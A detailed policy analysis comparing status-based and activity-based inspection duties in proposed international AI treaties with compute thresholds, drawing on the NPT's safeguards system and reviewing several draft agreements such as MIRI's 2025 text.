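# Status-based and activity-based inspection duties in AI agreements with compute thresholds

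## The two designs and their nuclear model

An international agreement limiting large-scale AI training would need a way to check that its parties comply, and the obvious one is to send inspectors into data centres. Its drafters would have to decide which states must admit inspectors and what triggers that duty. The duty can fall on states that the agreement names as frontier states, meaning those whose companies or agencies train the most capable AI models (in late 2026, the United States and China). Or it can fall on any state once the chips or training runs under its jurisdiction pass a set size. The choice determines which governments give up some of their secrecy and whether the clause still fits conditions five years later.

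As of early December 2026, no AI agreement with international inspections is in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on the parties' own reports and on national oversight bodies. Any assessment of either design therefore has to draw on unadopted drafts and older treaties, above all the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

### What inspectors could count

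Treaty drafters are drawn to compute, or computing power, because it is physical, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm onto a drive. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and those chips come through a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even sceptics accept this description, which comes from *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025). The paper's objections are discussed below.

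The chips also use a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard of comparison, draws up to 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that is hard to hide from a grid operator, though a determined state might manage it.

Most of the measurements use two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps, which has 26 digits or more for the largest models. An H100-equivalent measures hardware and is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Inspectors can use it to add up different kinds of chips, so 10,000 H100s and 10,000 chips half as fast count as 15,000 H100-equivalents.

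A compute threshold, the number above which a rule applies, can be set in FLOP, which measure computation done, or in H100-equivalents, which measure the capacity to do it. The difference is like that between kilometres driven and engine power. An inspector can count chips during a visit, but needs trustworthy records covering months to establish how many FLOP went into a model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what verification would involve, using an agreement between the United States and China as its example. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are and how many there are, by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that they stay there. Later generations of chips might confirm their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a fast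 enough reply proves that the chip is near the server. That would make some visits unnecessary, but only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. They also point to distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model together. A government that wanted to cheat could spread a forbidden training run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres as well as very large ones.

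How chips are used is harder to check than where they are or how many there are. A data centre full of AI chips may be training a new model or running finished ones for customers, and the building looks the same either way. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors test the register, for instance by re-running part of a declared job in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a large training run to have taken place.

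Another method limits what the chips can do. Inspectors would confirm that groups of, for example, 128 chips have fast links among themselves and slow links to everything else, so the chips can answer users but can't join a large training run. Most of these techniques need years of development, and Scher and Thiergart call a facility that two rival powers both trust "a tall order". They think physical access can often replace missing technology. If they are right, a near-term agreement would rely heavily on visits, and it would matter a great deal who has to accept them.

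### Status and activity

A *status-based duty* depends on a state's legal class, regardless of what the state is doing. An *activity-based duty* applies to any state once chips or training under its jurisdiction pass a set size. Exemptions can also be based on status, as is the best-known exemption in arms control.

The two designs can give different results. Suppose a state with no frontier developer of its own lets a foreign company build a data centre with 200,000 advanced chips. The state is now a host state, meaning one with large AI data centres on its territory, whoever owns or uses them. Inspectors would have no right to enter the site under a clause that names only the United States and China, but they would under a clause with a size threshold, as soon as the site passed it.

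If one of the two frontier states stops large training runs and uses its clusters to run finished models instead, its inspection duty continues under the status-based clause. Under an activity-based clause, whether the duty continues depends on the threshold's unit. A threshold in training FLOP no longer covers the state, but one in H100-equivalents still does, because the state still has the chips.

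The status-based design is much easier to apply, because anyone can read the list and nobody has to measure anything to find out which states are bound. But it has no way to detect changes in where the chips are. An activity-based clause applies wherever the chips are, but somebody has to know which states are above the threshold. This requires some declarations from states below the threshold too, and a way to check a government that reports nothing.

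### What the NPT actually does

The NPT bases inspection only partly on status, although it is known as the standard case of inspection by status. The status element comes from Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

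The five states that meet that criterion are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested a weapon in 1964. Because the criterion is a past event, nothing a state does now can change its class. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but could still join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it has never joined. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five can block under Article VIII.

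Article III puts the inspection duty only on non-nuclear-weapon states. Each agrees to accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The duty covers all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful activities, on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere. Even a country with no reactor and no uranium must have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, just as Japan must.

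The five nuclear-weapon states make no such undertaking about their own material. But like all other parties, they must not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless safeguards apply to the material.

How much inspection a state then receives depends on the nuclear material it has. The standard safeguards agreement, which governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971, measures this material in "effective kilograms". Plutonium counts at its weight. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, the share of fissile uranium in it. A facility that holds or handles no more than five effective kilograms a year gets at most one routine inspection annually.

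Above that level the ceiling depends on the type of plant. A reactor gets up to one sixth of a person-year of inspection. Where a plant other than a reactor or a sealed store handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is

30 × √E,

where E is the number of effective kilograms, and this maximum never falls below one and a half person-years.

The formula allows more inspection as uranium gets closer to being usable in a bomb, even if its weight stays the same. A tonne at 4 per cent enrichment, typical of fuel for power reactors, comes to 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, and a plant with nothing else gets at most one routine visit a year. A tonne at 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, comes to 810 effective kilograms, and the ceiling rises to about 850 inspector-days.

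The NPT and its safeguards agreements therefore use both triggers. A state's status determines whether it must accept inspection, and its nuclear material determines how much. The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements of the kind Article III requires, and five were the nuclear-weapon states. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, are outside the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities, material and other items. Their arrangement is close to a purely activity-based duty, since it applies to those items regardless of the state's status.

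The IAEA made nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is fairly few for so many states, and it is enough partly because many of them have almost nothing to inspect.

Those states have caused trouble of their own, however. Since 1974 a state with little or no nuclear material has been able to sign a "small quantities protocol", which simplifies its safeguards. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the old version, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. An AI agreement with a compute threshold would have many more states below the threshold, and its drafters would also be tempted to ask so little of them that inspectors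 would know nothing about them.

The nuclear-weapon states admit some inspectors under agreements called voluntary offers. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, President Johnson announced the American offer in December 1967 because Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that one-sided inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States lists the eligible facilities, leaving out any with "direct national security significance", and the IAEA picks from that list. The UK can remove facilities from its own list at any time for national security reasons (UK government, 2018).

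### Status can exempt or burden

The NPT's status-based design exempts the most powerful states, the five nuclear-weapon states, from the inspection duty. Their power partly explains the exemption, but so does the purpose of safeguards. Under Article III, safeguards serve solely to verify what a state has promised under the treaty. Nuclear accounting can verify the promise not to make weapons, which binds only the non-nuclear-weapon states. The five promised not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and accounting for the uranium in their power stations would verify neither promise.

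The exemption still left out a great deal of activity. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, when governments were working out the safeguards system around 1970, as many facilities were eligible under the American and British offers as there were in all non-nuclear-weapon states combined.

Drafters of an AI agreement could use status to place the inspection burden on the strongest parties, the opposite of what the NPT does. If only the frontier states promise to cap their training runs, there is a good case for inspecting only them. But drafters could just as well copy the NPT, letting the frontier states keep their large clusters while every other state opens its data centres to prove that it is not building one.

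Both clauses are status-based, but a government that is not at the AI frontier might welcome one and refuse the other. An argument against the NPT's division of states is therefore not enough to show that an agreement shouldn't name states. A third possibility is that every party accepts the same cap. In that case, the NPT's reason for exempting some states no longer applies, and an activity-based duty becomes the natural choice.

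Activity-based clauses also place inspection duties on some states and not others, although this is less visible. If the compute threshold is high enough, only two states may exceed it at signature, and the clause then covers the same states that a status-based clause would list. The two designs differ when a third state later exceeds the threshold, because only the activity-based clause extends to that state automatically.

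### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its generality, in how far anyone can restrict access to its inputs, and in the kind of strategic advantage it gives. They would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work. They object to nuclear-style governance of AI as a whole, which is much broader than a clause about inspecting large training sites. Some of the three differences matter much more to such a clause than others.

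AI's generality is a reason to limit the scope of inspections. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its politics have always been tied to nuclear weapons, whereas AI has uses in nearly every industry. Applying the formula in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers all material in all peaceful activities, to AI would send inspectors into banks and hospitals. This is a strong reason to have a threshold, probably a high one, but a much weaker reason to exempt the very largest training sites.

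Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control an input that nobody can get elsewhere. They think chips don't meet this condition because smugglers have reportedly carried advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may eventually match their foreign competitors, and better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given result.

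This is a serious argument against a policy of denying chips to others. An inspection duty requires less than denial, because inspectors only have to find and count the chips, whoever made them. Inspection still becomes harder, because each smuggled chip is missing from somebody's register and a second supply chain adds a second set of factories to watch. Better algorithms also let a developer stay under a fixed FLOP threshold while building a model that once took a training run well above it.

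The point about strategic advantage is the strongest objection to using the NPT as a model, and it applies almost entirely to the status half. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. (They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an unproven concept.) 1 January 1967 could serve as a dividing line because a nuclear explosion is an unmistakable event. No comparable event separates a frontier state from the next most capable one, so drafters who want two classes have to agree on a list of names or use a numerical threshold. The material half avoids this problem because it can use a sliding scale, as it already does with the effective kilogram and could do with H100-equivalents.

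Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy and took a more favourable view of the practice. She found that many of the comparison's uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary and examples of failures to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Likewise, the distinction between whether a state must accept inspection and how much inspection it receives would help a drafter even if chips had nothing in common with uranium.

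Chips and uranium are both physical inputs that pass through few hands. One study in Hatz's review, by Baker in 2023, concluded that verification of AI treaties could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrated on hardware. But an inspector can detect enrichment by sampling uranium at any time, while examining a chip reveals little about what it computed last month. Hatz records two further limits to the comparison from the literature. Chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to detect than hidden uranium. Developers can also release a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, after which anyone can copy them. Inspecting training sites cannot recover those copies, whichever states must accept the inspections.

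## How existing treaty drafts assign inspection duties

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published several proposals for international agreements on large AI training runs, some with full treaty text. Unlike the NPT, the five proposals described here exempt no named powers from inspection. They mostly set the same limits for every party, measured in computing power. But they also had to cover who sends inspectors and who can turn them away, and the most detailed of the five gives both powers largely to the United States and China.

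### Five questions for reading a draft

A draft's inspection article rarely contains all the rules on inspections. A second article may set out how a council must approve each visit, and a third may cover the treatment of states that never sign. Five questions bring these provisions together.

- Which states does the draft bind? The words "each Party" point to a duty for everyone who joins, while a list of names points to a status-based duty. It also matters whether the duty covers military computing.
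- What triggers an inspection? It may be the size of a cluster, the size of a training run or another state's suspicion, and a draft can use more than one of these.
- Who inspects? International staff, officials of a rival power and a government's own regulators report to different people, and the host will trust them to different degrees.
- Who can veto? One state may be able to stop a visit, another a training run or a change to the rules.
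- What happens to states that stay out? A treaty binds only its parties, so without some pressure on outsiders a host state can keep inspectors away by not signing.

Under the NPT, a state's nuclear status determines whether it must admit inspectors. In the AI drafts, status tends instead to affect who the inspectors are and who has a veto.

### Limits for every party in the 2025 draft

The fullest text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with notes explaining the drafting choices. The agreement is meant to halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which might take decades. Scher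 and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Article IV forbids every party to carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Many of those models are public and nobody can recall them, so the article also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance, while a smaller run does not. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses and think many would need further study.

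Article V requires any set of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a facility that the state has declared. Each party has 120 days from entry into force to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, which it must then update every 90 days. Owners may keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are.

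The limit on hardware helps to enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the hardware limit could train a small model without permission. Training a forbidden model would take much longer, because the same chips need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower hardware limit would leave less room for cheating but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

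Under Article VII, parties accept continuous on-site verification of how chips are used in every declared facility. Methods may include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-running declared jobs. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. The article allows less intrusive methods at sites that matter for national security. Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories, so that new chips enter the register as they leave the production line.

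All these duties are activity-based. A country whose only large cluster is a university's 24 H100s must declare it and admit inspectors, just as the United States must for a site with 200,000.

### Two states in control

Article III sets up two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body handles registers, standards and monitoring day to day. The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, oversees it. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the technical body's director-general and approves challenge inspections, which one party requests at a site in another party when it suspects a violation. The council acts by consensus, and either member alone can overrule the technical body. In an emergency, the director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under Article XIV, the council can amend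 the agreement for all parties. The other parties can recommend amendments but can't vote on them.

The two governments can also block individual training runs. Suppose that a university in Chile has 64 H100s and wants to train a model with 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the cluster five or six days. Chile, which has already declared the cluster, must now report the run to the technical body and provide the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the computation. Then an American and a Chinese inspector must come to the facility and approve the run in writing. They check, among other things, that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, because the agreement also restricts research into better training methods. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, and Article IV sets no deadline for their answer.

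The rule also binds the United States. A laboratory in Texas needs the same two signatures, so the United States must let a Chinese official stop a training run there. But Chilean officials have no say over that run.

Article IX, on the research restrictions, follows the same pattern. The United States and China interview AI researchers in other countries, whose governments may sit in on the interviews, and supply the auditors who work inside high-risk organisations. Council members are also the only ones who pay for the regular budget.

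Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by the distribution of power in AI. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that one by the United States and China alone would probably gain a couple of years. The limits therefore have to cover every country, but only these two are indispensable to the agreement. They also expect neither government to trust an international body's findings about the other, so each gets its own inspectors and access to the evidence. A small council can also change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

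The notes leave open which other states might join the council. According to the notes, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council will probably bargain over membership. The notes also compare the council to the board that oversees IAEA safeguards, but the resemblance is weak because that board has 35 member states and none has a veto.

### Inspections, disputes and force

Continuous monitoring works only at sites that a state has declared. Article X provides for challenge inspections at undeclared sites. Any party may request one, and the Executive Council weighs the evidence and decides by consensus. If the council approves the request, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials of another party may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave it. The accused state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. No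 party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council raises the limit.

Under the consensus rule, if the United States suspects a secret cluster in China, China has to agree to the inspection. Nothing in Article III or Article X takes away the vote of a council member under suspicion. India could request an inspection in either country, and that country could stop it. Both must accept continuous monitoring at their declared sites like everyone else, but each can refuse every challenge inspection on its own territory. That amounts to an exemption by status from the inspections that two distrustful rivals would most want to make of each other.

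Article X is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its default. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

Article X provides other ways to detect a violation by a council member. The United States and China each run their own verification effort with satellites and intelligence services. The technical body must also give them everything it learns, unfiltered, a right no other party has. Parties must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If one side refused an inspection, the other could infer something from the refusal but would not learn what was in the building.

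Under Article XI, a party that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the council, which can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. These decisions also require consensus, so the council cannot find against the United States or China unless the accused government agrees.

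Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try, may act without consensus to prevent it, by sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies the party must first try means such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Article II makes the evidence easier to supply by presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits of Article IV aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

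Many treaties don't state such threats explicitly. Scher and colleagues state theirs because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written rule can limit abuse. Chile formally has the same right as China, but few states could use it against a defended site. The council reviews each action afterwards, and here too a council member could block a finding against itself.

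Article VI creates a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making machines to states that stay out, although they could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centres. These states could also be attacked under Article XII, and because they never signed, they have not promised to tolerate an attack. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, remove its large clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A government that dislikes inspection therefore gains little by refusing to join, unless it can make its own chips and defend them.

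Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, needs separate treatment because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues propose copying its nuclear arrangement for AI inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### The same duties under a different council

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* closely resembles this text, and comparing the two shows how much of this text depends on the council. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Both drafts have limits of 10²⁴, 10²³ and 10²² FLOP, a trigger of 16 H100-equivalents and 120 days to declare every cluster, so Chile's register would look the same under either.

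The council that approves challenge inspections has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold a seat, and the parties to the treaty elect the other ten members. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. An inspection needs only a majority, so China could have to admit inspectors to a Chinese site even if both it and Russia voted against the visit. A new international agency conducts the inspections, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit must accept the officials it sends.

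The Chilean university would need the agency's approval instead of signatures from two foreign governments. The run could go ahead if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency would keep the details of a declared run confidential unless it found a violation, whereas under the November text the technical body passes them to the US and Chinese governments. Every party would help fund the agency.

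Status still matters in this version because five states have permanent seats, while the others must compete for theirs. But the five can be outvoted. The two texts impose almost identical duties on almost identical activities, but a government could reasonably sign one and reject the other.

### An exemption for an institution

The other proposals are less detailed about inspection. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a short draft treaty for a global compute cap. It bans civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires states to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. Each party reports the size and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips.

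This treaty's duty to admit inspectors is much weaker than that in the MIRI texts. Parties accept that independent evaluators will have to work inside their borders and promise to negotiate the rules in good faith. They make a similar promise about an international agency that would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. Until those talks succeed, no state has to open a data centre. The treaty names no privileged states, but it sends reports of suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. It has no penalty for staying out and would enter into force after only two ratifications.

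Miotti and Wasil also favoured an exception to the cap. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), their companion paper reserved development above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The idea was fairly common at the time. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let a joint laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP but would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Supporters hope such a laboratory would develop advanced AI safely and study how to control it. Wasil and others add that it could attract technical experts to the institutions that oversee the agreement.

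This exemption is status-based, because two identical training runs are treated differently depending on who carries them out. It is easier to defend than the NPT's division because it belongs to an institution instead of a state. However, somebody would still have to host the consortium's chips and sit on its board, and a draft that doesn't specify who will do this only postpones the argument about status. The draft should also state who inspects the consortium.

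Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption. Their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would cover public and private developers and both civilian and military models. A developer could train above a compute threshold unless auditors found the risk unacceptable, in which case the state would have to make sure that the developer paused. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would choose and revise the threshold, for which the proposal gives no number.

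The same institutes would do the most sensitive inspections, with access to a model's inner workings, while accredited private auditors would check developers' security and management. This builds on existing practice, since the British and American institutes had already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Site visits are one of several verification methods, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest an international institution might conduct them to reduce suspicion between states.

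Relying on national institutes is difficult between rivals, because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, and other governments would have to take its results on trust. An American institute's approval of an American model would hardly reassure China. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The treaty formally treats all parties alike, but a state without an institute would depend on the judgement of others. Marta Ziosi and others, whose work the review cites, recommend regional institutes for countries that lack a national one.

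Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership necessary for the treaty to work, but they give neither country special powers. They also set no penalties for countries that don't join. They consider trade measures and sharing the benefits of AI the most promising ways to attract members.

### Chips and markets as the lever

Two further proposals put pressure on outsiders at the centre. Both let a state choose whether to accept oversight, and make refusal expensive.

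*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from national rules that apply above a compute threshold, which several governments had set at around 10²⁶ FLOP. An International AI Agency would turn these rules into common standards and monitor whether states and companies followed them. It would also promote AI and help share its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. To press states to comply, members of a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could regain access.

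Inspections would come last in this plan, after countries had tested models, linked their safety institutes, agreed on standards and tried remote monitoring. Inspectors would then visit the largest clusters, perhaps opening a few racks at random to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield points out that the IAEA needed more than a decade after its founding to agree on its model inspection agreement, and that American drug companies fought inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

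In Belfield's account, withholding chips could work because advanced chips soon go out of date and a few countries control their production. It would also stop a state from becoming a "compute haven" that attracts developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract money. The arrangement gives those few countries great power, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could punish a state without a council vote if they stopped selling to it. Belfield accepts that critics may find this as unfair as the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent it.

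The larger gap is China's possible absence. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of rivalry, espionage fears and Chinese anger at American export controls. Such an agency may be enough to spread good practice among allies, but it could not verify an agreement that caps training in both frontier states, because its inspectors would have no access to one of them.

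In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an International AI Organisation certify whole jurisdictions. It would set standards for civilian AI and examine whether each state's rules and enforcement met them. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the proposal, a firm would need a national licence to train above a threshold, for which Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, and data-centre operators could turn away firms without one. A certified state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The proposal uses trade restrictions because international treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had some means of enforcement.

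Under this design, an international organisation mainly checks national regulators. Belfield traces it to the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering, and Horowitz and Kahn prefer the civil aviation model to the IAEA. An IAEA-style agency checks companies and their clusters, and may send in its own inspectors. Belfield treats the difference as one of degree, but it matters to a government that worries about foreigners in its data centres, since its own officials would make most of the visits if the organisation mainly checked regulators. As with national safety institutes, the weakness is that if a government wants its companies to break the rules, the regulator it controls is unlikely to report them.

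### Where status enters

The table sets out the answers for all five proposals, with the two MIRI texts in separate rows.

| Proposal | States it binds | What triggers inspection | Who inspects | Who can block or refuse | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, November 2025 | Every party | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a run above 10²² FLOP, or suspicion | Technical body and parties; US and Chinese inspectors for each monitored run | The US or China, each alone | No chip sales; possible sanctions or attack |
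| MIRI website version | Every party | The same | An international agency | A majority of a 15-member council | The same |
| Miotti and Wasil's compute cap, 2023 | Every party, including its military | Left to a later protocol; states declare large chip concentrations | Independent evaluators, later an agency | No named state; suspicions go to the UN Security Council | No penalty |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Every party, including its military | A run above a threshold still to be set | Safety institutes, private auditors, perhaps an international body | Safety institutes can require a pause | No penalty; trade and benefits as incentives to join |
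| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement, 2024 | States that join, probably without China | Large clusters and frontier training runs | National bodies, later the agency | Chip exporters, by withholding chips | No large purchases of the newest chips |
| Trager and colleagues' certification, 2023 | States that seek certification, for civilian AI | A run above about 10²⁴ FLOP, under national licences | National regulators, whom an international body checks | The international body, by refusing certification | Restricted trade in AI products |

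No named state in the table has an inspection duty that other parties do not have. Where the proposals specify a routine trigger, it is a quantity of chips or computation. Status matters in the choice of inspectors, the votes on a council, the membership of a consortium or the ownership of the chip supply. A draft can therefore be activity-based in its duties but status-based in who controls them, as MIRI's November text shows most clearly.

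A drafter can test whether a duty is status-based or activity-based by striking out every country's name. In the November text, Articles V and VII name no countries, so they would still require every state with a large cluster to declare it and admit inspectors. Article III would no longer list the council's members, and Article IV would no longer specify whose inspectors must sign before a training run can start.

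## Writing a duty that falls on named states

None of the drafts described above places an inspection duty on named states alone, so a drafter who wants one has little existing text to copy. The duty itself can be written in one sentence: each frontier state admits inspectors to every large AI data centre under its jurisdiction. Defining a frontier state is harder. The agreement can list states by name, set a date by which a state must have passed some milestone, set a test of capability, or let the parties decide by vote.

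### Four definitions

A list is the shortest of these. At the end of 2026 it would consist of the United States and China. Adding another state requires an amendment which that state must accept. A listed state can leave by amendment or by withdrawing from the whole agreement.

A cut-off date works as it does in the NPT, but the drafter has to invent a milestone, such as a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP completed before 1 January 2027. The United States would almost certainly meet it. China might not, or might deny it, because companies seldom publish how much computation they used to train their best models. A milestone of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably bring in China and perhaps France, home of the developer Mistral. I suspect negotiators would first agree on which states to include and then look for a threshold that includes them. After the date, no state can enter or leave the class. If the date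 is still in the future when governments sign, any state just short of the milestone has a reason to rush to reach it in time.

A capability test might cover any state whose developers have trained a model at least as good as the world's best model of twelve months earlier. At the end of 2026 that would probably mean the United States and China. Shortening the gap to three months could exclude China, because its best models seem to trail the American ones by some months. A state comes under the duty when one of its companies catches up and leaves it when all of them fall behind. Someone has to choose and run the tests, sometimes on unreleased models, and a company that wants to avoid inspection can deliberately make its model score poorly.

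A test might add a state to the class once its best model matches the world's best model of twelve months earlier. If the named states obey a cap and stop improving their models, then a year later that earlier model is still the world's best, so a newcomer stays outside the class until it has caught up with them. The drafter presumably wanted inspections to begin well before that. Measuring the gap in test scores instead of months avoids the problem.

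The parties could also vote, perhaps once a year, on which states belong to the class. A vote at the end of 2026 would probably name the United States and China, unless it required consensus, in which case each of them could keep itself off the list. Under a majority rule, governments without large clusters could impose the duty on others without taking it on themselves, and might leave friendly states off the list. A later vote can remove a state. Voting lets the parties consider things that no formula covers, such as signs of a secret military programme, but a government that signs can't know whether it will be on the list in five years.

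These definitions also require different numbers of signatories. A list requires only the states it names. A capability test or a vote can add a state only if that state has already joined and accepted that the duty might later fall on it. A capability test agreed only between the United States and China, for example, would not bind India. A drafter who wants the class to grow therefore has to recruit states that have nothing to inspect yet, and gives up much of the speed that makes naming states attractive.

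### What naming saves

The case for naming states starts from how few organisations train frontier models. Belfield argued in 2024 that international governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. He noted that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He also expected costs to keep most others out. He wrote that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030 but would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

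If frontier training stays that concentrated, inspectors who cover two countries will see most of the training that matters. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 190. They needn't agree on what everyone else receives in return, or on how a country with a single university cluster should report it. Naming the two states spares that country the register and visits that MIRI's drafts would require, and leaves inspectors free for the largest sites. It is also somewhat fair, because the governments whose companies create the risk are the ones that must accept inspections.

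Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if developers found much better algorithms or learned to spread training over many sites. The case for naming two states would also be weaker, because more countries could then do what only the largest companies can do now.

### What a list leaves out

A list of named states goes out of date. If a government not on the list financed a frontier developer in 2029, it would have no inspection duty until it accepted an amendment, and it would have little reason to accept one while its competitors were under a cap.

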